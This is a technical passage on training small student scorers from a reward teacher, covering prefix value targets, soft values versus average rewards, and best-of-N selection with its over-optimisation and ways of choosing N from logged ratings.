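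For a developer who runs one base model and can save its hidden states, a small ranker is worth trying first, because it trains in minutes and can use the same labelled pools as a larger student. However, an implicit reward may be harder to predict from hidden states than correctness or word overlap. To check, the developer can train a 1.7B student on the same labels and compare the average implicit reward of the answers each model selects from new pools. If the ranker's average is much lower, making it larger is unlikely to help, but using hidden states from more layers or tokens might.

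## Training the model to score unfinished answers

A student trained only on finished answers can choose the best of N, but guiding a model while it writes requires scores for unfinished answers. The teacher's log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so adding up only the tokens written so far (the prefix) gives one possible score. In theory, this score measures how good the possible endings are, with extra weight on the best ones, but it can be unreliable in practice. Many published value models instead learn the average reward of the endings.

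### What a partial log-ratio measures

The formula for the optimal policy applies to finished answers. To extend it to a prefix p, add up the optimal policy's probabilities for every answer that begins with p. Each of these answers has a reference probability of π_ref(p|x)·π_ref(y|x,p), where the second factor is the probability of finishing p as the answer y. The first factor is the same for all of them and can move outside the sum:

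π_opt(p|x) = π_ref(p|x)·E[exp(r(x,y)/β) | p] / Z(x)

The average E runs over the endings that the reference model would write after p. The soft value of the prefix is β times the logarithm of this average:

V_soft(p) = β·log E[exp(r(x,y)/β) | p]

A finished answer has no endings left to average over, so its soft value is its reward. The soft value of the bare prompt is β·log Z(x), because Z(x) is the same average taken over all answers. Taking logarithms of the formula for π_opt(p|x) then gives

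V_soft(p) − V_soft(x) = β·log(π_opt(p|x)/π_ref(p|x))

The partial log-ratio, multiplied by β, is therefore the change in soft value since the prompt. *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity for values divided by β. Rafailov and colleagues show that β times a single token's log-ratio equals that token's reward plus the change in soft value. When only the finished answer earns a reward, summing this equation over the tokens of any unfinished answer gives the same identity.

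*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* proves a version of this result for any pair of language models, even if neither is optimal for the reward the developers intended. In that version, r is the pair's own implicit reward, so Z(x) is 1 and the prompt's soft value is zero.

### Soft value and average value

The value defined at the start, the plain average reward of the endings, can rank two prefixes differently from the soft value. Suppose that β is 1 and the reference model is equally likely to start an answer with a safe opening or a risky one. Every ending earns 1.2 after the safe opening, while half of the endings earn 0 and half earn 2 after the risky one.

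| Opening | Average reward | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| Risky | 1.0 | 1.43 |

The soft value of the risky opening is log((e⁰ + e²)/2), or 1.43. The prompt's soft value is 1.32, so the identity gives the risky opening a partial log-ratio of 0.11. The optimal policy therefore chooses it 56% of the time instead of 50%.

The optimal policy favors the risky opening because the policy also changes how the answer continues. After that opening, it writes the good ending 88% of the time, for an average reward of 1.76. Raising the probability of the good ending from 50% to 88% incurs a KL penalty of 0.33, which leaves 1.43. The soft value of a prefix is thus the optimal policy's expected reward from that prefix, minus the remaining KL penalty. The plain average is the expected reward when the reference model finishes the answer.

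*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* also proves that the soft value lies between the average reward and the reward of the best ending. The soft value approaches the average as β grows and the best ending's reward as β shrinks. The risky opening's soft value is 1.93 when β is 0.1 and 1.05 when β is 10, and it falls below the safe opening's soft value once β exceeds about 2.4.

At small β, a rare good ending can dominate the soft value. If only one ending in a thousand had a reward of 2 and the rest had 0, the average would be 0.002, but at a β of 0.1 the soft value would be 1.31, higher than the safe opening's. The soft value is the right score if strong guidance will continue to the end of the answer and lead the model to the rare ending, while the average is right if the base model will finish the answer alone.

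### Learning the average by regression

To teach the value model the average, a developer has the base model finish many answers, scores each one, and trains the value model to predict that score from every prefix of the answer. This is called FUDGE-style regression, after a method Kevin Yang and Dan Klein published in 2021. FUDGE predicts from each prefix whether the finished text will have a chosen attribute, such as a formal tone.

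Squared error trains the model to predict the mean score, so if half of the texts with the risky opening get a final score of 0 and half get 2, the model learns to predict 1. *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* trained its explicit value model this way, using scores from a separate reward model.

For mathematics, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the score of a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the steps so far. This is the average reward if correct answers earn 1 and incorrect answers earn 0. A few sampled endings give only a rough estimate of it. For example, if three out of eight are correct, the estimate is 0.375 with a standard error of 0.17.

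*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) adds regression to the training of an ordinary explicit reward model. The Bradley–Terry loss still applies at the last token. A second term penalises the squared difference between each earlier token's score and the final score, and a third penalises jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. The training targets are preference labels and the model's own final score, rather than a log-ratio.

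Nikulkov then tested whether each kind of model could identify the preferred answer in a pair from only the first half of each. The comparison included an implicit reward trained with a DPO-style loss on the same preference data.

| Model size | Ordinary explicit model | Implicit reward | Explicit model with regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 48.0% | 73.6% | 63.5% |
| 1.7B | 52.3% | 75.3% | 57.6% |
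| 8B | 52.0% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| 14B | 60.1% | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| 32B | 60.1% | 78.3% | 88.9% |

The small models matter most for a student that has to run on little compute. At those sizes, the implicit reward was clearly better on half-finished answers but worse on finished ones. At 0.6B, its accuracy on finished answers was 78.2%, compared with 84.2% for the regression model. Regression barely changed the explicit models' accuracy on finished answers at any size.

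One of Nikulkov's examples shows how a useful prefix score behaves. The prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the answer contains 10 where 8 should be. The regression model's score drops sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers as later numbers match the sequence. The ordinary model's score jumps around throughout. The regression model's score is still only approximately an average, since Nikulkov found remaining errors that were larger for short prefixes.

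### Why ordinary reward models misjudge prefixes

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained the ordinary model's failure two years earlier in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. The Bradley–Terry loss for finished answers uses only the scores of complete texts, so it doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes. They prove that a model with the lowest possible loss can give a prefix any score. If it gave every prefix zero and scored only the complete text, guidance would have no effect until the last token.

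Real networks use the same weights at every position, so their scores for prefixes aren't completely arbitrary, but they are poor. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, tested existing reward models on the openings of answers in HH-RLHF pairs. The models gave the preferred answer's opening the higher score 57% of the time after five tokens and 60% after 50. No scorer could get close to 100% after five tokens, because many answers start almost identically.

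### Training on shortened pairs

In 2024, Rashid and colleagues addressed this by cutting both answers in a preference pair to the same length, keeping the original label, and training on the shortened pair with the Bradley–Terry loss. They prove that, with enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores determines the probability that an answer starting with the first prefix is preferred to one starting with the second.

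This score differs from both the average and the soft value. In the example with two openings, half of the answers with the risky opening score 0.8 above the safe answer, and the other half score 1.2 below it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the risky opening wins 69% of comparisons in the first case and 23% in the second, or 46% overall, so the safe opening gets the higher score. If a teacher supplies hard labels instead, the risky opening wins half of the comparisons and the two openings get the same score.

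| Training target | Preferred opening |
|---|---|
| Average reward | Safe |
| Soft value at β = 1 | Risky |
| Best possible ending | Risky |
| Shortened pairs, Bradley–Terry choices | Safe |
| Shortened pairs, teacher's hard labels | Tie |

Shortened pairs also make the scores depend on which answers happen to be in the dataset. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, criticise their own earlier method using an example with three comparisons. The best answer beats a second answer, which beats two others that start the same way as the best one. The opening shared by the best answer and the two worst wins only one of the three comparisons, so the opening of the second-best answer gets the higher score.

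Xie and colleagues keep the shortened pairs but filter them. They want a scorer to meet two conditions. The first, score consistency, requires that if one finished answer scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that such a scorer can guide a model to the highest-scoring answer, whether the model picks single tokens or longer chunks.

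Most scorers cannot satisfy strict score consistency. The risky opening would have to score at least as high as the safe one, because it can lead to an answer scoring 2 rather than 1.2, and no higher, because it can also lead to one scoring 0. The two openings would have to tie, which would give the decoder no guidance in choosing between them. Training can therefore only approximate the condition.

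The second condition, preference consistency, requires the scorer to rank two prefixes as people would. The two conditions often conflict, because a prefix can read well and still lead to a worse answer. Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 as stand-ins for people, and with five-token prefixes, these judges preferred the prefix of the better answer less than 45% of the time.

In this method, the developer cuts both answers in each training pair at several random lengths. A reference reward model scores the two prefixes, and the developer keeps the pair only if the prefix from the preferred answer scores higher. The remaining pairs get more weight when the reference model's confidence is higher, so a pair with a score gap of 3 counts about 3.6 times as much as a near-tie.

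The tests used two Llama models and six ways of applying the scores, on HH-RLHF prompts. GPT-4 judged whether each selected or steered answer was at least as good as the base model's. The new scorer raised the rate at which this was true in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 6.3 percentage points. But one of the larger gains, 6 points, came from choosing the best of 64 finished answers, which doesn't require scoring unfinished ones. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from the extra training or the reference model rather than from better judgement of unfinished text.

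### Scoring every next token at once

A value model that scores one text at a time is slow for token-level guidance. If the decoder considers 20 possible next tokens, the value model has to score 20 extended prefixes at every step. Rashid and colleagues' 2025 model has the same structure as a language model, with one output per token in the vocabulary. Each output is the value of the prefix with that token added, so one pass scores every possible next token. On Reddit summaries, generation took 2.99 seconds on average, compared with 19.4 seconds for guidance that scored candidates separately.

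The speed comes from the output layer, so a student could use this design with any training target. Rashid and colleagues chose the value of the best possible ending. They train the value of a prefix to equal the highest value among its one-token extensions, which links it step by step to the value of the best finished answer.

They justify this target with an example similar to the risky opening. One prefix leads to rewards of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. Regression values the first at 0 and the second at 4, so guiding generation with these values steers it away from the best answer, which has a reward of 6. They argue that a value should not depend on the behavior of the language model it is supposed to improve.

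But the language model does write the rest of the answer, and if the guidance is too weak to prevent the bad ending, choosing the first prefix gives a reward of −6 half of the time. The best-ending target also tends to give prefixes similar scores, because a model can follow almost any bad opening with a correction and a good answer. The soft value is a compromise that favours the first prefix in this example when β is below about 3, but gives little weight to endings that the reference model would almost never write.

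### Why credit for single tokens is uncertain

Because the identity holds for any pair of language models, every partial log-ratio is the exact soft value of the implicit reward that the pair has learned. That value may still be unreliable, because the reward may be wrong on most of the possible endings.

Suppose a correct solution has two steps and an implicit reward of 2.0. One model could assign all 2.0 to the first step, and another could assign it all to the second. A loss on whole answers is the same for both. Under the first model, other endings after step one should also score well, while under the second, step one made no difference. The training data can show which model is right only if they include those other endings. Gao and colleagues add that the scores may instead reflect formatting that happens to accompany correct answers.

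*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* trains a log-ratio on whole answers. The researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems and labelled each one correct or incorrect. The cross-entropy version of the loss raises σ(r) for correct solutions and lowers it for incorrect ones, where r is the total implicit reward. The log-ratio for each step then serves as that step's score.

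Training on whole answers avoids the need to label steps. The older method labels each step by sampling several endings after it and counting how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight endings each, that takes 80 extra solutions per problem. By the paper's estimate, collecting the data and training take 38.8 times as much computation as training on whole answers. The log-ratio still did better at choosing among finished solutions, and adding step labels did not improve it further.

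Choosing among solutions is an easy test of step scores, because errors in dividing credit among steps can cancel out in the total. ProcessBench is a harder test, in which the scorer has to find the first wrong step in a worked solution to a mathematics problem, or recognise that there is none. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, is high only if the scorer does well on both correct and faulty solutions.

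Gao and colleagues' Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) keeps the log-ratio but trains it at every token. It first divides the partial log-ratio by the number of tokens so far:

v_t = (β/t)·log(π(p_t|x)/π_ref(p_t|x)), where p_t is the first t tokens

The loss is the average over all t of −log σ(v_t − m) if the finished solution is correct, and of −log σ(−v_t − m) if it is incorrect. The margin m pushes the scores of correct and incorrect solutions further apart. A correct first step will appear in both successful and failed solutions, so its score comes to reflect how often those solutions succeed. IPVRM therefore uses a log-ratio to learn something close to an average value, not the soft value of a separately defined reward.

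| Starting model | ProcessBench, whole answers | ProcessBench, every prefix | Best-of-N, whole answers | Best-of-N, every prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 25.4 | 39.1 | 25.1 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.2 | 45.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |

Training on every prefix helped much more with finding errors than with choosing among finished answers. One reason is that the answers in the best-of-N test came from the same model as the training answers, while ProcessBench solutions have a different format. This fits the earlier finding that implicit rewards depend heavily on wording. Q-RM, an explicit model trained on pairs of answers, scored within a point of IPVRM on ProcessBench for three of the four starting models, so the log-ratio form isn't essential.

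With Llama 3.1 8B, Nikulkov's regression model scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, and a log-ratio trained on whole answers scored 43.2. A 72B model trained with labels for individual steps scored 78.3. Its larger size accounts for some of that lead, but labels for whole answers still seem to be a poor substitute for step labels when the task is to locate an error.

The best weighting of prefixes depends on how the model will be used. When Gao and colleagues gave later prefixes more weight, the 0.6B model's average best-of-N accuracy on one mathematics test rose from 45.2% to 46.5%, but its ProcessBench score fell from 39.1 to 37.2. Giving early prefixes more weight had the opposite effects.

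Even with this training, changes in score at single tokens barely predict whether a solution will be correct. The researchers cut solutions at random points, tried the five most probable next tokens at each, and let the model finish. The prefix's score predicted correctness somewhat better than chance, with an AUC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. The change in score from the added token had a correlation of only 0.02 with correctness. The researchers sampled only one ending per token, which makes weak effects hard to detect, but a student trained on these single-token changes would probably learn mostly noise.

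### A listwise loss on values

The soft value can also be learned from complete answers, without trusting the teacher's division of credit. Choi and colleagues sample K answers to a prompt, choose a random length t, and cut every answer to its first t tokens. With pᵢ for the shortened answer and V for the predicted value divided by β, the loss is

L = −Σᵢ exp(rᵢ/β)·log[exp(V(pᵢ))/Σₖ exp(V(pₖ))]

This is ListNet's loss, except that the targets come from the finished answers and the predictions come from their prefixes. The target for each prefix reflects only one ending, but averaging over many groups gives the expected exp(r/β). Choi and colleagues prove that the best-fitting V is the soft value divided by β, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt and t, so it doesn't affect comparisons between prefixes of the same length.

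For stability, their program divides the weights exp(rᵢ/β) by their sum in each group, which changes what the model learns from small groups. In groups of two, with one risky and one safe opening and a β of 1, the original weights give the risky opening a 56% share, which matches the optimal policy. The divided weights give it 46%, the same as the Bradley–Terry choices above, so the safe opening ranks higher instead. The difference shrinks in larger groups because the sum varies less. A developer who wants soft values would therefore do better to use large groups or divide by a single constant for each prompt.

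GN-IVO replaces the value function V with the partial log-ratio of the policy being trained. It therefore trains no value network, and learning the values and improving the policy become the same step. Choi and colleagues took rewards from answer checks in mathematics and from explicit reward models or image–text similarity for other tasks. Training a student model that outputs a single score would require the version with a separate V, which the paper derives but does not test.

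The experiments show that prefixes can add useful information. On a chat task with a 3B Llama model, the policy's average reward was 3.37 when it was trained on prefixes and 2.56 when it was trained only on whole answers. On summaries, which are short, the two averages were nearly equal, at 3.35 and 3.40. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so they may overstate how well both versions typically perform.

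OREO, which trains a separate value network on prefixes, usually did worse on the text-generation tasks than DRO, a related method that treats the whole answer as one step. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning an accurate value at every token. An inaccurate value model can be worse than none, so a developer should test the student's prefix scores before using them for guidance.

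### Copying the changes in token scores

Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, train a network to reproduce how post-training changes a model's logits (its raw token scores), rather than to produce values like the networks above. At each position, the network reads the text so far and outputs an adjustment for every token in the vocabulary, which the system adds to a frozen base model's logits. They train the network so that the combined system predicts the next token of example conversations. The network therefore learns from demonstrations rather than from preferences or a teacher's log-ratio.

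Under the prefix-value identity, the log-ratio of each next token in a system tuned to the optimum is the change in soft value that the token causes, divided by β. The network's raw adjustments match these log-ratios only up to a constant at each position, because adding the same constant to every adjustment there leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding up the raw adjustments therefore doesn't give a prefix's value. The log-ratios have to be computed from the probabilities before and after adjustment.

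A network trained with one model can steer a larger model from the same family. The table gives scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test that GPT-4 grades.

| Base model | Full fine-tuning | With 1.1B network | With 7B network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.93 | 4.62 | 5.96 |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.23 | 4.74 | 6.34 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.08 | 4.92 | 6.56 |

The 7B network, trained with the 7B base model, matched full fine-tuning on the 13B model and came fairly close on the 70B model. The 1.1B network was much weaker everywhere. A small network on the base model's hidden states did even worse, scoring more than three points below full fine-tuning. Tiny rankers on hidden states had good results, but a ranker only has to produce one number per answer, while adjusting logits requires tens of thousands at every token.

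Small networks also learned to correct weaknesses specific to the small model they trained with. A penalty on the size of the adjustments reduced this. With the 1.1B network, the penalty raised the 70B model's score on grade-school mathematics from 12.4% to 24.9%, but also raised the rate of toxic output from 42.1% to 70%. Transfer to a model with a different vocabulary worked poorly, because one token in the first vocabulary may correspond to several in the other.

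In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use preference pairs to train a similar 1.5-billion-parameter network for models that answer questions about images. The loss is computed only on whole answers, but the decoder uses the network's probability for each next token as guidance. They report fewer invented details in answers from base models of 7 to 27.5 billion parameters. Guidance can evidently help even when training does not determine how much credit each token gets, although their token scores are log-probabilities rather than log-ratios against a reference model.

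### Labelling prefixes for a student

No published experiment seems to have trained a scalar student on a teacher's partial log-ratios, so the choice of labels has to be based on the evidence above. The simplest option is to reuse the answer pools the developer has already labelled. Every prefix of an answer gets that answer's standardised reward as its target, and training with squared error teaches the student to predict the average target for each prefix. The model's hidden state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so one pass over an answer gives the student's scores for all its prefixes. Sixteen answers of 500 tokens each provide 8,000 labelled prefixes but only 16 different labels, so the student still needs many prompts.

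This option uses only the teacher's totals, the part that its training constrained. It also averages over endings that the base model wrote, whereas a partial log-ratio measures value over the reference model's endings, which can be quite different. If the reference model can usually finish a difficult proof and the base model can't, the partial log-ratio will favour starting the proof, and the base model's answers will suffer.

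Partial log-ratios are most attractive when the base model is also the reference model and guidance will continue throughout the answer. They give a different label at every token without further sampling, and Nikulkov's results suggest that they distinguish half-finished chat answers well. The ProcessBench results are a reason for caution about using them for mathematics. The listwise loss is an alternative for learning soft values from the same pools, because it needs only the final rewards.

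A developer can test directly whether the student or the partial log-ratio better scores unfinished answers for a particular teacher. The developer takes two openings of equal length for each of 200 prompts, lets the base model finish each opening 16 times, for 6,400 answers in total, and averages the teacher's rewards for each opening's finished answers. The developer then drops pairs whose averages are too close to rank reliably, and counts how often the student and the partial log-ratio each give the higher score to the opening with the higher average. Repeating the test with openings of 20, 100 and 300 tokens shows how early in an answer the scores become useful.

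## Choosing the best of N answers

A student that scores finished answers can be used directly for best-of-N selection. For each new prompt, the base model independently generates N answers with the same settings used for the training pools, and the system returns the one the student scores highest. The system should discard answers that hit the length limit, because the training pools contained no such answers.

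*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every answer correctly is optimal for choosing the best of N answers, whatever the value of N and the gaps between its scores. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a perfectly accurate scorer can do worse than a less accurate one. In practice, fitted value models make mistakes, and N determines how much those mistakes matter.

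### How far selection moves the base model

Give each answer a percentile u, the share of the base model's answers that score no higher. The best of N answers lands at or below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Selection therefore makes an answer at percentile u about N·u^(N−1) times as probable as the base model does. The KL divergence from the base model is the average logarithm of this ratio over the selected answers, or log N plus N − 1 times the average of log u. That average is −1/N for the best of N, so

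KL ≤ log N − (N−1)/N

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The last column of the table gives N/(N+1), the highest possible win rate against a single base-model answer.

| N | Limit on KL (nats) | Highest win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that the KL formula is an upper bound, though many earlier papers had used it as an exact value. The derivation above assumes that the base model never writes the same answer twice. If the model has two equally probable answers, selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at N = 16. For long answers the formula is nearly exact. If no answer has a probability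 above one in a million, the error at N = 16 is less than 0.0005 nats.

The limit depends on N, not on the scorer. A student that gave every answer a fixed random score would move the base model just as far without improving the answers. The KL measures how strongly the system selects, but whether the selection helps depends on the quality of the scores.

### Two errors that add up

Selection favours overrated answers. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually exceeds what the item is worth. The student learns the teacher's errors and adds its own, so on a common scale,

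student's score = true quality + teacher's error + student's error

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality. Suppose that quality has a variance of 1, the teacher's error 0.5 and the student's error 0.25. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is then expected to exceed the average by 2.34 in score, but by only 2.00 in teacher reward and 1.34 in quality.

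A student that copied this teacher perfectly would raise the gain in quality to 1.44. Removing the teacher's error but keeping the student's would raise it to 1.58. A developer should therefore find out which error is larger before trying to improve the student.

With errors of this kind, increasing N always improves the chosen answer, but by less than its score increases. Quality falls as N grows when the errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

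### A pool where the student agrees and quality falls

In the following pool of eight answers, answer 1 is long, confidently worded and wrong, and the teacher's score for it is too high. Quality is a human rating out of 10.

| Answer | Tokens | Teacher's reward | Student's score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 2 | 220 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 9 |
| 3 | 240 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 8 |
| 4 | 200 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 7 |
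| 5 | 210 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 6 |
| 6 | 190 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 230 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 8 | 180 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1 |

The student's ranking agrees closely with the teacher's. The student puts the same answer first and swaps only answers 4 and 5. Kendall's rank correlation is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (27 − 1)/28, or 0.93.

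One pool of m answers is enough to estimate the result of choosing the best of N for every N smaller than m. The answer ranked kth in the pool is the best of N randomly drawn answers with probability C(m−k, N−1)/C(m, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Weighting the answers' outcomes by these probabilities and adding them up gives the expected outcome of selection.

| N | Student's score | Teacher's reward | Quality |
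|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1.96 | 2.02 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 2.48 | 2.57 | 5.2 |
| 8 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 2.0 |

The student's score and the teacher's reward keep rising as N grows, but quality peaks at N = 2. A perfect copy of the teacher would also return answer 1 at N = 8, so more training on the same labels would not help. The student tends to give longer answers higher scores, even though they tend to be worse. Across the pool, length has a correlation of 0.61 with the student's score and −0.34 with quality.

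Overrated answers are usually rarer than this, so a flaw that never appears in a small trial can still cause significant problems when N is large.

### Measurements of the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of over-optimisation with what amounts to a teacher and its students. An explicit reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these hard labels and used them for best-of-N. The gain in the large model's score followed

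gain = d·(α − β·d), where d = √KL

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the one in the tuning objective. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that d, or four times the KL. A gain that peaked at N = 64 would not return to zero until N reached roughly 900,000, so the decline is slow. The researchers chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it at N = 60,000.

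Larger students and students with more data reached higher peaks. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, students of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as much data raised the score substantially, but four passes over the same data scored no higher than one. Extra passes may still be worth a try, since Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that explicit reward models can benefit from more than one.

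*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) measured how the peak gain depends on the amount of training data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and students of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on those labels, selected from up to 8,192 answers. The peak gain grew in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest student with noisy labels. Under either law, each further improvement of the same size takes far more data than the last. The paper's theory also implies that the KL divergence a student can usefully support grows with log M, so a student with more training data can support a larger N, but the theory doesn't supply the constants needed to calculate that N.

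Both experiments treated the labelling model's scores as correct, so they measured only how far the student model's scores differed from them. The labels came from explicit reward models, not log-ratios.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, checked the selected answers against known correct ones. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 answers per problem, and OASST, an explicit reward model trained on human labels, chose among them. The table gives the percentage of selected answers that were correct.

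| Benchmark | OASST, best N | OASST, N = 512 | OASST with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school mathematics | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty lowers the scores of unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's hidden states on ordinary base-model answers, and its prediction error measures how unusual a new answer is. Training this network requires no quality labels, so a developer could add the penalty to a student. But on the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model than with it, so the reward model made results worse there and needed replacing.

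In one example, OASST ranked a wrong answer first out of 1,000. The answer was long and contained step-by-step reasoning, but it gave a difference of 50 pounds of laundry instead of 100 and wasn't in the required format. The penalty favours answers in the usual format, so part of the rise and fall may reflect formatting rather than reasoning.

As N grows, average true quality can change direction more than once. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem that it does so at most once for any bounded measure of quality, which would simplify the search for the best N, but the theorem is too general. Suppose that quality is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th percentile of score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. Average quality is then 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 50 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. Experiments usually show a single turn, but a developer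 should test the N planned for deployment and not extrapolate from smaller ones.

### Estimating the value of N from logged answers

Measuring quality at every N as shown above requires a quality rating for every answer in each pool. A deployed system's logs often contain much less, such as one answer per prompt with a rating from the user who saw it. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the value of best-of-N from such logs.

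The usual approach gives each logged answer a weight equal to its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. These probabilities are often unavailable, but for best-of-N the answer's rank supplies the ratio:

w = (F^N − G^N)/(F − G)

F is the logged answer's percentile, and G is the share of base-model answers that score strictly lower. The developer estimates both by sampling more answers to the same prompt and scoring them. When the base model rarely repeats an answer, w is close to N·F^(N−1), the ratio from the KL calculation. At N = 4, a logged answer at the 90th percentile has a weight of about 2.9, and one at the median has a weight of about 0.5.

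Weighting the ratings alone gives noisy estimates, so the method adds a model that predicts ratings. The estimate for each prompt is

predicted rating of the selected answer + w·(actual rating − predicted rating of the logged answer)

The first term averages over all the ways to choose N answers from the sampled pool, and the same pool works for every N. The second term corrects for the predictor's errors. If the predictor is 0.1 too high everywhere, the first term is 0.1 too high, and the second cancels this on average because the weights average 1. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust. Here the ranks give unbiased weights, so a poor predictor adds noise but no bias.

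Estimates for individual prompts can look absurd. For example, if the predicted rating is 0.7 for the selected answer and 0.8 for the logged answer, and the logged answer has a weight of 2.9 and an actual rating of 0, the estimate is −1.6. Only the average over thousands of prompts is informative.

Schweisthal and colleagues propose two rules for choosing N. Value Maximization takes the N with the highest estimate. Safe Improvement calculates a lower confidence limit for each N's gain over a single answer and takes the N with the highest limit, or uses N = 1 if no limit is above zero. The limits account for the developer comparing many values of N on the same data.

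The rules were tested on GSM8K with three base models and two explicit reward models, OASST and a 1.7B Skywork model. The logs held one answer, marked right or wrong, for each of 3,973 problems. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on new problems compared with N = 1.

| Scorer and base model | Always N = 256 | Predictor alone | Value Maximization | Safe Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
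| OASST, Gemma 2 2B | 4.23 | 4.84 | 4.51 | 3.98 |
| OASST, Llama 3.2 3B | −0.51 | 0.33 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| OASST, Qwen3.5 4B | −1.50 | −0.28 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Skywork, Gemma 2 2B | 23.71 | 23.71 | 22.91 | 20.57 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.2 3B | 15.92 | 15.92 | 15.07 | 14.12 |
| Skywork, Qwen3.5 4B | 3.11 | 3.11 | 2.91 | 2.23 |

With the better scorer, the largest N was a good choice, and choosing N more cautiously only reduced the gain. With OASST and Qwen, the best choice was N = 1, but Value Maximization chose a harmful N in 73% of repetitions. Safe Improvement did so in 14%, although the confidence limits should have kept the rate to about 5%.

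The guarantee holds only for large samples. At N = 256, almost all the weight falls on logged answers in the top few per cent, so the 3,973 problems carry about as much information as 25 equally weighted ones. Extending the range of N to 512 raised the harm rate for Qwen from 14% to 33%. Developers with a few thousand logged ratings should leave values of N this large out of the comparison.

The predictor alone did better than Value Maximization in all six cases, which weakens the practical case for the correction. Its estimates were biased, but by nearly the same amount at every N, so the bias hardly affected the choice. The researchers had fitted this predictor to correctness labels for 3,500 other problems, and many developers don't have such labels. In a simulation with a much worse predictor, relying on it alone led to a harmful choice every time, while both corrected rules achieved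 nearly all of the available gain. The correction is therefore mainly useful as protection against a bad predictor.

### Testing the student before deployment

A developer who can collect ratings directly should test the student on about 300 prompts not used in training, with 64 base-model answers to each. Both the student and the teacher score every answer. The developer also needs human comparisons, and can reuse those from the teacher's test if they weren't used to fit the length correction or the loss.

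Top-1 agreement is the share of pools in which student and teacher rank the same answer first. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) uses it to compare models that rank answers by likelihood. It also uses a looser version, which measures how often one model's top answer is among the other's top k. Random guessing would give a top-1 agreement of 1 in 16 for pools of 16 answers. Low agreement may be harmless, because the top two answers can be almost equally good.

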